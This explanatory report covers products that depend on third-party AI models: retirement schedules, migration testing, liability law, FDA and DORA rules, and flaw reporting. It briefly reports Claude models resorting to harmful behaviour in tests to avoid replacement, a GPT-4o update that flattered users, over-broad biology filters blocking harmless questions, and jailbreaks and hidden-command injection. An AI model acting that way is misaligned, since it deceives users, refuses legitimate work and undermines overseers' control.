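# Support lifetimes and liability for products built on third-party AI models

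## How a product comes to depend on another company's AI model

Many products now work only because they contain an AI model that another company made, or send requests to one over the internet. Usually this is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many different products can use. Training one takes so much capital that few companies do it, as Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, and most others buy or borrow one. If the model later becomes unavailable, changes or proves dangerous, somebody has to repair the product, warn its users, replace it or pay for the damage. The company that sells the product may have no way to repair the model.

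A hypothetical company starts selling a home voice assistant in the EU in January 2028. Buyers can expect to use it for seven years, so the first units should still be running in January 2035. The assistant can operate the oven and the heating. It has no model of its own, so when someone speaks to it, it sends a request over the internet to another company's model. It always uses the same snapshot, meaning a fixed, dated version of the model, rather than a name that always points to the newest version. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of what happens to applications when providers shut models down, cites trackers that put a model's life at six to twelve months, far less than the seven years buyers can expect from the assistant.

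### The parties, and what each can see and change

The model provider develops the foundation model and supplies it to others. It holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), decides which versions to offer and sets the safety filters around them. It also knows most about where the model fails. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how anyone will actually use them. For example, a provider that answers requests from an accounting tool and from the voice assistant may not know that the voice assistant can turn on an oven.

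The cloud host runs the model on its computers. The host and the provider may be the same company, and the roles overlap in other ways too. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps a network of about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 model providers and using more than 13,000 public documents. The map leaves out private deals. It shows OpenAI offering its models through Google's cloud, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud.

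The choice of host also determines which company handles a product's data, so two products that use the same model can leave their records with different companies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs other companies' models in a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it copies the model provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither customers' requests nor the model's answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, handles the data itself when customers use Claude through Anthropic directly or through Microsoft's Foundry service. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company handles the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

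The product maker builds the model into a product and sells it under its own name. EU product laws call this company the manufacturer. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, calls it the "provider" of an AI system, a term easily confused with "model provider". The product maker writes the instructions that go with each request and decides what actions the model's answers can trigger. It can see its own code and records, but it can't see inside a model that runs on someone else's servers. Reed and colleagues note that such firms are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer, even though they shape the model for the setting where harm occurs.

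A business customer, such as a landlord who installs the voice assistant in rented flats, buys the product for its own trade. The landlord knows the flats and the tenants, and can change the settings or take the device out, but probably doesn't know about faults that companies further up the supply chain have already found. The end user sees only what the device does, and can change some settings or unplug it. Reed and colleagues add the recipient, who feels the effects without having helped to produce them. In this example, the recipient might be a neighbour whose flat fills with smoke.

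No company in this supply chain sees all of it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate the problem with an imagined workplace support chatbot. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classes the result as a mental health crisis, another model writes a reply based on that classification, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. They ran no experiment, but the mechanism is plausible because each component does roughly what its owner built it to do, and the combination still goes wrong. Tests of the model alone would miss this. According to Reed and colleagues, warnings also fail to reach other companies because companies keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality.

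### Three forms of dependence

A product maker can call a model over the internet, run a downloaded copy, or fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further on the maker's own data. This choice largely determines who can act when something goes wrong.

| Form of dependence | Who can fix the model | Who can switch it off | Who holds the evidence after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
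| Calling a model over the internet | Model provider | Model provider or cloud host | Provider or host, for a short time; product maker, if it kept logs |
| Running a downloaded open-weight model | Product maker, or a firm it hires | Whoever runs the copy | Product maker |
| Fine-tuning someone else's model | Product maker for its own training; provider for the model underneath | Provider, if the model runs on its platform; otherwise product maker | Both, in pieces |

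The voice assistant reaches its model through an API (application programming interface), which one company's software uses to send requests to another's. If the model has a fault, the product maker can reword its instructions to the model, add its own checks or switch to a different model, but it cannot correct the model itself. It also cannot keep the model available after the provider retires it, whereas a company that builds on an ordinary software library can keep using an old version for as long as it likes. Kim writes that every request to a retired model fails from the shutdown date. Microsoft's cloud responds to these requests with an error code that means "gone".

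*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that applications built around one model's quirks can be hard to move to another model, which ties them to a single provider. Kim's evidence, from code changes that developers published on GitHub, supports this only in part. Of the projects that named their replacement model, only 8% had moved to another provider. But the simplest applications, which only send text, needed a median of six new lines of code to replace the model, so many developers may have stayed with their provider because staying was easy. Applications like the voice assistant, in which the model operates tools, needed 63. These counts also leave out the testing that a careful maker would do before letting a new model operate an oven.

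Providers do not keep a product's requests and the model's answers for long. OpenAI by default keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Customers that want their data stored in Europe must first get approval for special retention controls, two of which keep almost all customer content out of the logs. Anthropic does not keep conversations by default, except those with its newest models, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Both companies may keep material longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. On Bedrock, the customer sets the retention policy, though some models are available only if AWS retains data for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Bedrock keeps a full log of requests and answers only if the customer turns it on, and AWS states that only the customer can see it. From autumn 2026, Anthropic is phasing in an option to keep its safety-monitoring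 data in storage that the customer controls.

A household may take months to bring a claim after a fire. By then, the only record left could be logs kept by the product maker, which is the company the household is likely to sue.

When a product causes harm, the model is also evidence. According to research cited by Brown, the most important accountability measure is to preserve the system as it was when the harm occurred, so that investigators can examine it later. If the model is behind an API, only the provider or its host can preserve it. Kim reports that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. Preserving the weights does not, however, give an injured person's expert permission to run tests on them.

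An open-weight model is one that permitted users can download and run without the provider's help. The provider cannot switch off these copies, and if it publishes a corrected version, the product maker has to install it. A maker with the expertise can also repair the model or pay a specialist to repair it, as Brown notes of open-source components generally. If the voice assistant's maker had used an open-weight model, no other company could have ended the product by retiring a model, but the maker would have had to run the model for seven years at its own expense, in the device or on servers.

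Downloaded models are hard to trace, which makes it harder for a provider that discovers a flaw to warn the people who have the model. Brown points out that people can download a model without telling its developer. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, at more than two million, and cites a finding that dependencies on models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Some makers may not have a reliable list of the models in their own products. After an accident, however, the maker has the exact model, and an expert could in principle give it the same request again. Neumann and Singh caution that the software around an open model can still be opaque.

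When a maker fine-tunes a provider's model, either company may be at fault if the product fails. A maker might, for example, train a model on thousands of household commands so that it handles them better. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that such changes can unintentionally weaken the original developer's safety features. The maker may know too little about the underlying model to notice, and the provider cannot foresee every modification. After an accident, the maker has its training data, while the provider has the base model and, if the training took place on its platform, the tuned model. Each would need the other's material to show whose work caused the harm.

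A tuned model on a provider's platform also lasts only as long as the provider allows. In May 2026 OpenAI told developers that it was limiting self-service fine-tuning and that tuned models would keep running until it deprecates their base models. Existing active customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum. Microsoft sets separate end dates for training a model and for running it. For GPT-4.1, training stops when the base model retires, and tuned versions run for another year. When a tuned model is retired, the customer loses more than with an ordinary model because the tuning does not carry over to a successor. In Kim's data, fine-tuned applications needed a median of 693 new lines of code, though that figure comes from only 62 cases.

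### When the model retires, changes or proves unsafe

Retirement is the planned end of a model's availability, and the provider usually announces it in advance. The product fails unless its maker moves it to another model in time. The failure may not be visible. In 8% of the genuine migrations in Kim's hand-checked sample, the application's own code had hidden the error, and one dog-breed identification program answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A heating control that likewise fell back on a constant answer could run for weeks before anyone noticed.

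A model can also change while the product keeps calling it by the same name. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists what the provider controls: the snapshot that a general name points to, the routing of requests among several models, the safety filters and the rules on tools. The voice assistant's fixed snapshot protects it when a general name moves to a newer model, but gives less protection against new filters around the model. A snapshot also has its own end date, and in 6 of 118 migrations that Kim's coders examined, a fixed snapshot directly caused the trouble.

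A model may also turn out to be unsafe. A researcher, a regulator, the provider or the product maker may find that it can do harm, perhaps by obeying commands hidden in a web page or by misjudging when an oven should be on. Unlike a retired model, an unsafe one still works, so every home that has the product stays exposed until someone acts. The provider may respond with a withdrawal, which is the removal of a model from use because of a safety, legal or political problem, often at short notice. To a household, this would be like a retirement without the warning, though a downloaded copy of the model would keep running.

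Responding to one of these events can cause another. A manufacturer that replaces a retired model changes the model in every home at once, and a provider that withdraws an unsafe model may shut down heating controls in winter.

### Keeping a product secure, keeping it working and paying for harm

Three legal obligations bear on all this, and people often run them together.

Williams and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity standards for manufacturers of products with digital elements, including AI systems. The Act also requires these manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, during a support period.

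Keeping a product working means that it continues to do what the buyer was entitled to expect. The relevant law is EU consumer law, mainly two 2019 directives, one on the sale of goods and the other on digital content and services.

In the EU, the main law on compensating people for injury or damage is the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they are liable for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. In the US, state tort law mostly governs compensation.

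Consumer sales law protects the buyer, while product liability law can also protect people who never bought the product, such as a neighbour. New EU product rules usually cover only products that reach the market after a set date.

Suppose the voice assistant's maker fixes every security hole on time, but one evening someone asks for the oven to be turned off, the model returns the command to turn it on, and the kitchen burns. Nobody attacked the device, so prompt security updates don't protect the maker from a claim. Consumer sales law mainly covers the device, which the maker might have to repair, replace or refund, while product liability law covers the damage to the kitchen. Now suppose instead that the provider retires the snapshot in 2030 and the maker does nothing. The device may still be secure, and nobody has been harmed, but the speaker no longer controls the heating. If the heating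 stays off in January and the pipes burst, there is also the question of who pays for the damage.

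## How AI models are retired and replaced

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the usual way. On 30 September 2026 the company told developers that it would retire the model, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. The old model worked until 30 November, when products that still requested it began to get errors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a model in this notice period as "deprecated", meaning that it still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement.

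### From announcement to shutdown

A product maker can easily miss the announcement that a model is being retired. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but tells those who reach it through a cloud platform to look up the dates themselves. Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a model and later sends a reminder to the owner of the cloud subscription, who may not maintain the product. The maker's own customers hear only what the maker tells them. Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they picked another model. Make's users could switch models themselves, unlike a household with a voice assistant.

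A host may close a model to new customers before shutting it down. Microsoft generally does so 12 months after launch. It applies this rule to each subscription separately, so a maker that opens a new subscription cannot use a closed model there, even if it already runs that model in an old one. Google Cloud blocks new access one month before the shutdown. On Amazon Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to a model during its notice period if they don't use it for 15 days, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life*. A maker that keeps an older model only as a standby would have to send it some traffic to keep access.

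| Service | Promised notice for a planned retirement | What the product receives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Error 404 ("not found") |
| Google's developer API | At least 2 weeks for previews; dates for other models announced case by case | Error 404, or answers from a newer model |
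| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Error 410 ("gone"), or answers from a newer model |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail |

The Bedrock figures come from AWS's *Model lifecycle* and apply to models added to the platform on or after 7 September 2026. Most get six months, and each model's information card shows which period applies. Smaller hosts may promise much less. DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before it switches a model off, though it may adjust this for models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These periods apply to planned retirements, and OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model sooner if it has safety or compliance problems.

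In practice, developers get less notice than the table suggests. Anthropic's five retirement announcements in 2026 each gave 60 to 62 days' notice, while its June 2025 announcement for Claude 3 Opus gave more than six months. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told developers that GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. That three-month notice is half the minimum OpenAI states for generally available models, and OpenAI gives no explanation in its schedule.

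Google has replaced its models fastest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it announced in a single changelog entry that the model was deprecated and that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and will start sending requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, nine weeks later. Developers got two weeks' notice of that change, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's changelog.

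Published dates also conflict and change. In December 2025, Google listed June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a customer trying to plan for that date complained that the only replacements available were previews. Google later moved the earliest date to October and eventually rerouted requests from 1 December, so customers who had rushed to leave by June had not needed to. The model also became unavailable once by accident, months before the announced date. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, a thread on Google's forum, developers reported "not found" errors and production systems going offline. Service later returned, but Google gave no explanation in the thread.

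### An error or a silent substitute

A product maker can at least detect a failed request easily. On Bedrock, the error message is "This model version has reached the end of its life", according to slides by quiver (2025). The voice assistant's maker could program the device to announce that voice control has stopped working, and users could still control the oven with its knobs.

A substitute keeps the product running on a model that its maker may never have tested. Google's rerouting does this even when the maker requested a specific version by name. This contradicts a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* (Vu_Thanh_Tung), which told a developer who asked about hard-coded model names that requests to a retired name fail and do not redirect. That is still true of some Gemini models, but not of 3.7 Flash. Support also depends on which Google service the maker uses. Google Cloud's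 *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, five weeks after Google's developer service began rerouting both.

On most types of Azure deployment, customers can accept an upgrade whenever Microsoft names a new default version, accept one only at retirement, or refuse upgrades, in which case the product stops working on the retirement date. Customers who reserve fixed capacity never get automatic upgrades. Customers who do get them may have had little chance to try the new model in the same setting. When Microsoft moved customers of its regional service from two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1 on 31 March 2026, GPT-5.1 had not previously been available on that service, though they could have tried it on Microsoft's global one.

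A product maker can also make the substitution itself. *No access to Gemini 3* describes an agent that alpersoy built on the platform MindStudio. The agent had run for weeks when it returned a "not found" error because Google had shut down a preview model. MindStudio set up a fallback that moved its customers' agents to Gemini 3.1. This was quick and probably what most customers wanted, but nobody first checked how the new model behaved in each product, so it would be a poor policy for a device that controls an oven. An untested substitute might still be better than nothing for heating in winter.

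### How long models last

The next table shows the lifetimes of 15 well-known models, five from each of three providers. The dates come from the retirement pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud and from Google's changelog. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the start date is the one in the snapshot's name, which can be a few days before the public release. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the end date is the day Google began sending requests to another model.

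| Model | Start | End | Life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 12.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29.3 |
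| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | 24 Sep 2024 | 24 Sep 2025 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 4.7 |
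| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 1.8 |

The median life is 15.8 months, somewhat longer than the six to twelve months that Kim cites. Excluding the two shortest-lived models raises it to 16.1 months. The median is 13 months for Anthropic's five models and almost 20 for OpenAI's. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it probably understates the life of the newest models, because a 2026 model that will last two years has no end date yet and so is left out.

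With a model life of 15.8 months, the maker would have to replace the voice assistant's model five times in seven years if it adopted each new model on launch day, which it won't. If it needs four months to test each model and switch to it, it gets less than a year of use from each and needs seven replacements.

The replacement a provider recommends may itself be close to retirement, so a product maker that follows the recommendation can have to migrate twice. In a June 2026 schedule, Microsoft recommended replacing GPT-4o mini, due to retire on 1 October, with GPT-4.1 mini, due to retire on 14 October. The same schedule recommended replacing o3-mini, due to retire on 2 August, with o4-mini, due to retire on 16 October. Google advised users of Gemini 2.0 Flash to move to Gemini 3.5 Flash when the older model shut down in June, then deprecated 3.5 Flash four months later.

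The same snapshot can also have different end dates on different hosts. OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, but Microsoft had scheduled it to run until February 2027. For GPT-4.1, the date on Microsoft's Azure comes first, in October, and OpenAI's follows in January. A product maker can therefore keep the same model for some extra months by moving to another host. Microsoft usually allows a model 18 months from launch, but it allows 12 for the OpenAI models it has launched since December 2025.

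### Why providers retire models

Providers retire models mainly because of the cost of serving them. A host loads a model's weights into the memory of specialised chips, and chips holding one model cannot answer requests for another. A model with few users therefore ties up expensive machines that its provider would rather use for a new model. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Google also cited capacity when it limited its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to people who had already used them. OpenAI cites reliability and easier model choice, and in a September 2025 notice in its *Deprecations* it also cited declining use of the affected models.

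Safety also plays a part. Both OpenAI and Anthropic describe their retirements as making way for safer models. In one prominent case, devoted users campaigned to keep a version of GPT-4o while critics wanted it gone. One critic, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, argued that its training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. But several providers sell continued access to models they are retiring, which suggests that safety is not the usual reason. OpenAI invites customers to ask about dedicated capacity after a shutdown. On Bedrock, some models have a period of "extended access" before they retire, at a price the model provider sets. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Barking Iguana reports, this was $6 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $30 per million output tokens, twice the original price.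 AWS also allows private arrangements between a customer and the provider after the end date, so a product maker with enough money and a large enough order can keep using a model for longer.

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording any preferences they express about the development of future models. Its reasons included the loss to researchers and users, the models' possible welfare, and safety, since some Claude models had resorted to harmful behaviour in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic hopes to make past models available again one day but hasn't promised to, so the voice assistant's maker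 can't plan on regaining access to a retired model.

### Why a replacement is not a drop-in part

Changing the model's name takes one line of code, but requests written for the old model may then fail. Anthropic has removed temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, from the current version of its API, and requests that still include it get an error. A maker that had turned the temperature down to make its product more predictable can no longer do so. Google's newer models reject some settings and message patterns that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, so a request that Google reroutes to the substitute can still fail.

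Other changes don't show up in error rates. Examples in a summary of Microsoft's migration advice (news.baeke.info, 2026) include answers in a different format, longer and more hedged summaries, missing fields in structured data, and tool calls in a new order. In the voice assistant, a tool call is the model's instruction to a device. If the old model always set the oven's temperature before switching it on and the new one reverses the order, the maker's code may do something unintended.

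*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the problem widely known by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The March version correctly identified whether numbers were prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. The share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. This last result is the most useful to product makers, because a product that fed the model's code straight into another program would have broken even if the model was no worse at programming. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying primes over the same months, so newer versions were not always worse.

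OpenAI's 2025 tests show the same unevenness in later models. One test, PersonQA, asks factual questions about public figures and measures how often a model answers correctly and how often it invents facts. According to the system cards OpenAI publishes with new models, o3-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and invented facts in 15% of cases, while its successor o4-mini answered 36% correctly and invented facts in 48%. The larger o3 was also more accurate than its predecessor o1 (59% against 47%) but invented facts more often (33% against 16%). OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false. Microsoft's schedule nevertheless names o4-mini as the replacement for o3-mini. A product that relied on o3-mini guessing less often would have become more informative but much less reliable after the switch. These figures don't predict how often an assistant would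 misread a request about an oven, because PersonQA questions are very different from household commands and the models were tested without web search.

Replacement models are often better than the ones they replace. OpenAI found that, in conversations typical of ChatGPT, the share of factual claims containing errors was 26% lower for GPT-5's main model than for GPT-4o. But a product maker cannot tell from this average which of its product's requests will now get different responses.

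Replacing a model can also change a product's speed and cost. Google says existing products should keep working when they move from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, because both models accept the same requests at the same prices. But Carbon can spend longer reasoning about complex tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive, and Google advises developers to check how long their software waits for an answer before giving up. A voice assistant that reports a failure after three seconds could stop working for some commands even though the new model interprets them correctly.

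### Replacing a model in a product

The maker of the voice assistant would start with a test set of household commands, each paired with the correct action. The set should include vague requests ("turn it off"), requests the assistant ought to refuse, and odd phrasings that have caused trouble before. The maker keeps the set the same from one model to the next, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the model.

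Next the maker runs both models on the test set. OpenAI recommends comparing outputs, speed and cost on representative requests before switching, and a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini migration guide*, advises repeating earlier evaluations until the new model is at least as good as the old. A model with a better overall score can still fail on commands that the old one handled. If the old model gets 970 of 1,000 commands right and the new one 975, the new model may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 20 others. Users will complain about those 20 kinds of command because they used to work, so the maker has to read the new failures one by one.

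Acceptance thresholds should depend on the harm an error could cause. A 2% error rate might be acceptable for playing the wrong song, but not for turning an oven on when the user asked to turn it off. Small test sets cannot show that such dangerous errors are rare enough. If a model makes none in n independent trials, the maker can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 flawless trials, the rate could still be as high as one in 333 commands. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, which the maker could run automatically. It would be simpler, and probably safer, to have ordinary software check every oven command and ask the user to confirm it, whichever model is in use.

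A test set detects only the problems its maker thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, and none of the tests it used to make that decision measured flattery.

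This is why makers also run the new model beside the old one on real requests. At first the new model receives copies of live commands, but only the old one acts on them, and the maker studies the cases where they disagree. Then the maker moves homes to the new model gradually, starting with a small share. On Azure, customers with reserved capacity can run the two models side by side and move traffic themselves. Microsoft can also move it for them in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime, but that leaves little time to notice a problem.

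If something goes wrong with the new model, the maker can roll back to the old one, but only until the old one is retired. With 60 days' notice, a maker that spends two weeks testing, two rewriting the instructions and two moving homes to the new model has about two and a half weeks left in which it can roll back. A heating control that switches models in May will not be used on a cold night until after the old model is gone, so the maker cannot roll back if a problem appears only in cold weather.

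A maker can get some protection by keeping a tested set of instructions for another company's model, and switching to it if the first supplier retires a model too quickly or the replacement fails the tests. The second supplier retires its models too, so the standby needs the same tests about every 16 months. Some makers may find no suitable second supplier, or no suitable replacement from their current one. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the maker of a family wellness app had to keep its processing in Canada, but Google offered the recommended replacements only through global, US and EU locations. The developer's notice gave 20 October 2026 as the retirement date, and Google added Gemini 3.8 Flash in Canada on 9 November. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* describes another customer, who ran large batches of requests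 through a fine-tuned Gemini model and found that tuned versions of the newer models did not support batches.

Replacing the AI model in a device may make the device a new product in law, depending on how much the change alters its risks.

### Medical devices and banks

For most products, the maker decides how much of this testing to do. In two sectors the law already regulates the step.

In the US, a company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness generally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. For many devices this means a new "510(k)" submission, in which the company argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In December 2022 Congress added another route for devices that are bound to change. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company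 can submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make the planned changes without a new submission.

Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, final since December 2024, a company's plan for modifying a device should have three parts. The first describes each planned modification specifically enough for the company to verify and validate it. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. The third is an impact assessment that weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The device must keep its intended use throughout, and the company should not go ahead with a change that fails its own criteria.

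A company might sell software that drafts radiology reports from scans using another company's model. If the software maker's plan for changes covers only retraining on new scans, replacing the underlying model falls outside it and would probably require a new submission. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. That is longer than the 60 days' notice of retirement that Anthropic and Microsoft promise, and the maker would also need time to test the replacement.

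A company could write the replacement into its plan from the start, with a locked set of test scans, a minimum score for each type of finding, and a limit on how much performance may fall for particular groups of patients. It is uncertain how far the FDA would accept this. A plan to use "whichever model the supplier recommends next" seems too vague, since nobody can describe that model yet. A plan to move to a later snapshot in the same family, with the same inputs and outputs, is more likely to be accepted. Automatic substitution is hard to reconcile with any plan, because the model changes before the company has run its protocol. A device maker on Azure would have to switch off automatic upgrades and accept that the device will stop working if the model isn't replaced by its retirement date. The company could avoid this problem by running an open-weight model itself, but it would have to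 pay for hosting.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the technology services they buy. A model that a bank reaches over the internet would very likely count as such a service. When the service supports a critical or important function, Article 28(8) requires the bank to have an exit strategy that deals with the failure of the supplier, a decline in the quality of the service, and the end of the contract. The bank must identify alternatives and write a transition plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

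Suppose a bank uses another company's model to screen payments for fraud, and the provider retires the snapshot but offers a successor. The contract continues, so the bank can stay with the provider, but it must treat the new model as a change to its systems. Article 9 requires it to record, test, assess, approve and verify such changes in a controlled way. The bank will need its exit plan if the successor misses more fraud than the bank can accept or blocks too many honest customers. By then, it needs to have tested another model on its own past payments. Naming a second supplier in a document would not be enough, because the instructions and thresholds that worked with the first model may not work with the second.

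The Act sets no accuracy standard for fraud models and does not require advance approval of a replacement, as the FDA may. For critical or important functions, Article 30 requires the bank's contract to include an adequate transition period, in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere or brings the work in-house. The length must suit the complexity of the service. Forty-five days, the shorter of Bedrock's two notice periods, would be hard to defend for a system that screens every payment a bank makes.

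## When a model already in use is found unsafe

A product maker has weeks or months to replace a model that is retired on schedule, but may have only a few hours to replace one that is found unsafe. It may also go on running a dangerous model because nobody withdraws it. Much depends on who notices the problem, whom they tell, and whether anyone still controls the copy of the model that the product uses.

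### Why a model flaw is harder to fix than a software bug

When ordinary software turns on an oven by mistake, a programmer can usually find the lines responsible, fix them and check that the fix worked. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) contrasts such software, which follows instructions that people wrote, with AI systems, which follow probabilistic rules learned from large amounts of data. A flaw in a model may therefore be a tendency that can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Suppose the voice assistant's model mistakes "off" for "on" once in 10,000 oven commands. An engineer who tries the command 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake. But if 50,000 homes each give two oven commands a day, it happens about ten times a day.

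A complete repair may also be impossible. A provider can train a model further so that it gives dangerous answers less often. But *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that one common form of this training, which uses human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without directly removing its ability to produce them. A user may still find wording that gets round the safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 2026) says that probably no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

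A repair can change other behaviour too. Filters that block dangerous questions about biology also block some harmless ones. Anthropic later had to revise the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model to reduce such errors, according to a notice listed with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A product maker whose software was never dangerous can lose a working feature because of such a repair.

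A flaw in a model can affect every product built on it, and sometimes products built on other models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that AI failures may transfer between models, so it recommends that several organisations share the work of dealing with them. Switching to another company's model might therefore not solve the problem for the voice assistant's maker.

Piao and colleagues also describe the view that AI flaws need no special treatment, because a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. This is right for the household using the product, which suffers the same harm either way. But repairing a model is different, because the people repairing it can only make the failure rarer and must then decide how rare is acceptable.

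### How a warning travels, and where it stops

Almost anyone can be the first to notice that a model is unsafe. In the cases below, a consumer group tested a toy, and security researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a way around another company's safeguards. With the voice assistant, the first to notice would probably be someone in a kitchen with the oven on.

That person would complain to the product maker, which must then work out whether the fault lies in the model, its own instructions to the model or the microphone. The complaint may not reach that stage. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI companies on reports of security flaws and found that 36% had no channel for them and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Most companies that build applications on generative AI had policies that did not mention AI reports. Vendors most consistently accepted reports of breaches of ordinary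 security goals, which were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations (answers in which the model invents things). A security team could reasonably close the household's complaint as out of scope because nobody attacked the oven.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition of a flaw, which Longpre and others developed in 2025. It covers any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm, so the oven would qualify. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main model developers.

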